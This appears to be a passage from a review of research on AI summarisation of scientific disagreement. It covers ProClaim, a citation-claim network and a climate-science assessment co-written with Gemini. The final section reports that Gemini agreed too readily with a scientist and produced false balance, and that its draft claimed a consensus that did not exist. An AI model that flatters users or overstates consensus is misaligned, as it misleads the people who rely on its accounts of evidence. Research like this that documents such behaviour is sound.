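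The LLaMA and Qwen models' merged summaries also scored oddly high for showing disagreement, all above 6, even though the models writing them had almost no information about it. The judge may have rewarded contrast between aspects of a film instead. LLaMA 3B's merged summary of *The Words* praised the performances and visuals and criticised the plot, script and pacing. A reader learns that the film has strengths and weaknesses, but not that critics disagreed about any of them. GPT-5, working from the reviews themselves, wrote that the performances and the look of the film "receive some praise", which at least hints at a split. The team inspected summaries of 50 films and also found that GPT-5 explicitly distinguished majority and minority views when it had the full reviews. Merging therefore probably discards information that a strong model would use.

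An obvious change would be to give the writing model the counts, such as "56 of 94 critics liked the plot", as well as the winning opinions. The software can calculate the counts from opinions it has already extracted. Even then, the method would be harder to apply to research, because film critics mostly judge the same few things, while two papers on the same drug may measure different outcomes in different patients. The seven marks also leave out the critics' reasons.

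### Storing evidence by source and stance

A model that reads many papers usually keeps them all in its context, the text it can take in at one time. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, tested whether a model does better with organised notes. Their system, ProClaim, starts with a claim such as "CSK directly activates SRC" (CSK and SRC are proteins). It searches for papers, and a small language model extracts the relevant facts from them. ProClaim saves each fact in a file outside the context, with its source and its stance towards the claim (support, refute or neutral).

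The system reads this file before choosing its next search. After each round, a small neural network estimates whether the evidence is sufficient. The search stops once that estimate reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. The main model then answers "support", "refute" or "uncertain".

Ai and colleagues tested ProClaim on 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases covering molecular biology, nuclear physics and astronomy. It gave the right answer for 73% of the claims, compared with 68% each for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which had the same search tools. ProClaim did better on three of the databases, and the coding agents did better on the other two, both in molecular biology.

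This test always counts "uncertain" as a wrong answer. ProClaim gave that answer for about an eighth of the claims, Codex for a seventh and Claude Code for a sixth. When the systems gave a definite answer, ProClaim was right roughly 83% of the time, Claude Code 82% and Codex 79%, so much of ProClaim's lead came from answering "uncertain" less often. That helps when every question has a settled answer, but "uncertain" may be the best answer to an open question.

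The test has no open questions, because the correct label is always "support" or "refute". One of the databases covers proteins that switch genes on or off. A claim from it counted as supported if at least five papers agreed on the direction of the effect, and as refuted if every sentence the experts had collected denied it. Claims with mixed evidence were left out. The instructions also told the systems to answer "refute" if a thorough search found no support, so a lack of evidence for a claim counted as evidence against it. A dispute like the one over quantum critical points in cuprates would have no correct label in this test.

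A second experiment, on 200 of the claims, is more relevant to summaries. Ai and colleagues gave the same model the papers that ProClaim had found, in different forms. The model answered correctly 65% of the time from the abstracts, 70% from the full text where it was available, and 77% from the stored facts. An agent that searched for itself and kept the papers only in its context scored 60%, or 63% when it also received extracted facts with each search result. More reading doesn't always help. On 406 of the claims, a model was right 60.3% of the time with one abstract chosen by experts, but only 52.2% of the time with five abstracts from a simple search.

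These results support keeping notes, though ProClaim also uses several times more computing power than the systems it beat, and most of the tests relied on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a summary, such a file is useful because it keeps a minority finding attached to its source until the writing starts. ProClaim reduces the file to a one-word verdict, but a summariser could report its contents instead, such as "eight papers support the claim and three contradict it". Ai and colleagues did not test this. It would also have the weaknesses of vote counting unless the file recorded which papers share data and how good each one is.

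### Recording how papers receive one another

Researchers also state their disagreements when they cite one another. The earlier search for words such as "controversy" found signs of dispute in only 0.3% of citing sentences, partly because scientists often criticise politely. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) instead used a language model to read the paragraphs around each citation. The study used 127 papers on 3D point cloud segmentation, the task of labelling the points in a 3D scan as, say, road or tree.

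The model recorded what the citing paper claimed about the cited one and labelled each claim as a critique, an adoption of the earlier work, a benchmark comparison or neutral. A claim could have several labels. Of the 8,260 claims in the resulting network, 723 (about 9%) were critiques. This figure and the 0.3% measure different things, since "this method is slow on large scenes" is a critique but not a scientific controversy.

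To report on how the field received a paper, the system collects every non-neutral claim about it and sorts the claims by label. It keeps up to 15 with each label, choosing ones that differ as much as possible. A language model then writes up to 500 words on the paper's strengths, its limitations, its use as a benchmark and its overall reception. An ordinary retrieval system struggles with this task because it tends to return passages in which a paper describes itself.

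Ding and colleagues had each system write reports on ten papers three times, and GPT-4o compared the results. The table shows how the reports compared with those produced using ordinary retrieval.

| Criterion | Claim network better | Retrieval better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information density | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| Source diversity | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| Coverage of perspectives | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Balance and fairness | 10 | 5 | 15 |

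The network made the reports denser in information, and this was the only statistically significant difference. There is no good evidence that it made them cover more perspectives or treat those perspectives more fairly, which matter most for conveying disagreement.

In a smaller comparison on six papers, the claim network did worse than GraphRAG, which links the people, things and ideas in a collection and has a language model summarise each cluster of them. GraphRAG's reports drew on more diverse sources in all six cases, but the two methods tied 3 to 3 on coverage of perspectives. The claim network cost about a twentieth as much to build and use. No specialist judged any of the reports.

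The design could misrepresent a paper's reception in two ways. The first author labelled 150 passages by hand and judged 74 of them neutral, but the model had marked 16 of those 74 as positive, so the network may make a field look more approving than it is. Choosing the most varied claims also hides how common each criticism is, because a complaint found in thirty papers may get the same single line as a complaint from one critic. Printing the number of papers beside each complaint would largely fix this second problem.

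### Thirteen climate scientists and Gemini

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water south at depth. Scientists disagree about how close it is to a tipping point, beyond which it would collapse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists assessed the question with a writing tool based on Google's Gemini. The scientists had different specialities, and only a minority had published directly on the circulation. All 13 co-wrote the paper with Google DeepMind staff.

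Gemini wrote an outline, which the scientists revised. It then expanded the outline into a full draft, choosing sources from a collection of about 1,660 papers. The scientists revised the draft section by section, and four of them made a final pass over the whole report. They went through 104 versions in five weeks and logged 46 hours and 33 minutes of work. The participants estimated that a comparable report would usually take 100 to 200 hours. No group worked without AI for comparison, and the log didn't include any work done outside the tool.

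Buck and colleagues report that the scientists contributed 58.3% of the final report's content, meaning that 168 of its 288 sentences had no counterpart in Gemini's draft. The scientists did not necessarily type those sentences, since Gemini made about 80% of the revisions, following their instructions.

The team also reports that 93.9% of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final report. But sentences counted as matching if they dealt with the same theme, even if the scientists had reversed the meaning. For example, the draft stated that the scientific community "has achieved consensus" that the circulation is weakening, and that human influence is a significant cause. The matching sentence in the final report states only that the evidence suggests it "may have weakened" since the mid-20th century. The draft sentence counts as retained even though this was one of the most important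 corrections in the project.

The history of that sentence shows how an unwarranted claim of consensus can get past reviewers. Gemini's first outline already contained the phrase "Consensus on ongoing AMOC weakening" (AMOC stands for Atlantic meridional overturning circulation). The scientists left the phrase in when they revised the outline, which went through 16 versions. Gemini then added the part about human influence, and the scientists removed the whole claim only when they revised the text. In a survey afterwards, four of the 13 agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, three disagreed and six were neutral, but people may not notice when a draft anchors their thinking.

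### What the scientists added on tipping points

Gemini's draft of the section on tipping points had 606 words and cited three papers. After four scientists had worked on it for about four and a half hours, it had 1,662 words and 13 references.

The draft covered both sides and would have done well on a coverage score. It described early-warning signals, which are statistical changes that can precede a collapse, and the argument that climate models make the circulation too stable, as evidence of an approaching tipping point. Against this, it gave the IPCC's judgement that a collapse before 2100 is very unlikely, along with stabilising feedbacks, false alarms from early-warning signals and detailed models that show a more resilient circulation.

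Its sources were much less balanced. It cited two papers for the IPCC's judgement that it also used as evidence of a higher risk, and the title of one warns of a "forthcoming collapse". It cited nothing for the stabilising feedbacks. Only the third paper, which criticised early-warning signals, belonged mainly to the side that doubts an imminent collapse. A reader who checked the references would have thought that side's case weaker than it is.

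Much of the text's balance came from the outline, which the scientists had already revised with Gemini's help. The table compares the outline's material on tipping points before and after that revision.

| Point | Gemini's outline | Revised outline |
|---|---|---|
| Models may be too stable | Evidence against an imminent collapse | Evidence of an approaching tipping point |
| Early-warning signals | No objections | May be ambiguous, and uncertain when based on indirect records |
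| Detailed models showing a more stable circulation | Absent | Included |
| Standard models that weaken but rarely collapse before 2100 | Absent | Included |

The first row corrects an argument that Gemini had put on the wrong side. If the models are too stable, the real circulation is closer to collapse than they suggest. But the revision left another error uncorrected. Both outlines describe the circulation's movement of salt as a stabilising feedback, whereas the final report explains that this feedback makes an abrupt collapse possible.

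Elsewhere in the final report, the scientists added disagreements about the physics behind the tipping point, so readers can see why the experts disagree. The draft said that records of past climates "demonstrate" that the circulation has two stable states, one strong and one weak or collapsed. The final introduction says that evidence and theory suggest it "may" have several. The report also describes a debate over how much Southern Ocean winds drive the circulation. If they play a dominant role, a sudden collapse is less likely. The scientists also added the "meltwater paradox", which is that most models need much more fresh water to weaken the circulation than reconstructions of past events indicate, and measurements suggesting that the circulation has been more stable recently than researchers had thought.

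Buck and colleagues also report that the scientists went from medium to low confidence that human influence caused the circulation to weaken. In their example, however, "medium confidence" in the draft referred to whether the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times. In the final version, "low confidence" refers to whether human influence alone explains a long-term decline, which is a stronger claim. The new wording is clearer, but the two labels apply to different statements, so they don't show a change of mind about either one.

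Human guidance can also introduce errors. When a scientist pressed Gemini to take account of a study with conflicting results, it sometimes gave that study more space than the rest of the evidence justified. This false balance came from the AI's tendency to agree with its user. Eight of the 13 scientists found it too agreeable at least occasionally. None completely trusted it to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence, and four didn't trust it at all.

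The final report states how confident the group was in various conclusions but not how its members' views differed. Members also differed on the report's quality. Eight were satisfied with it, three were neutral and two thought the report needed a significant overhaul. Buck and colleagues surveyed all 13 members about the tool. Asking each of them for the probability of a collapse before 2100 would have taken a few more minutes and shown readers the spread of views in this small group.
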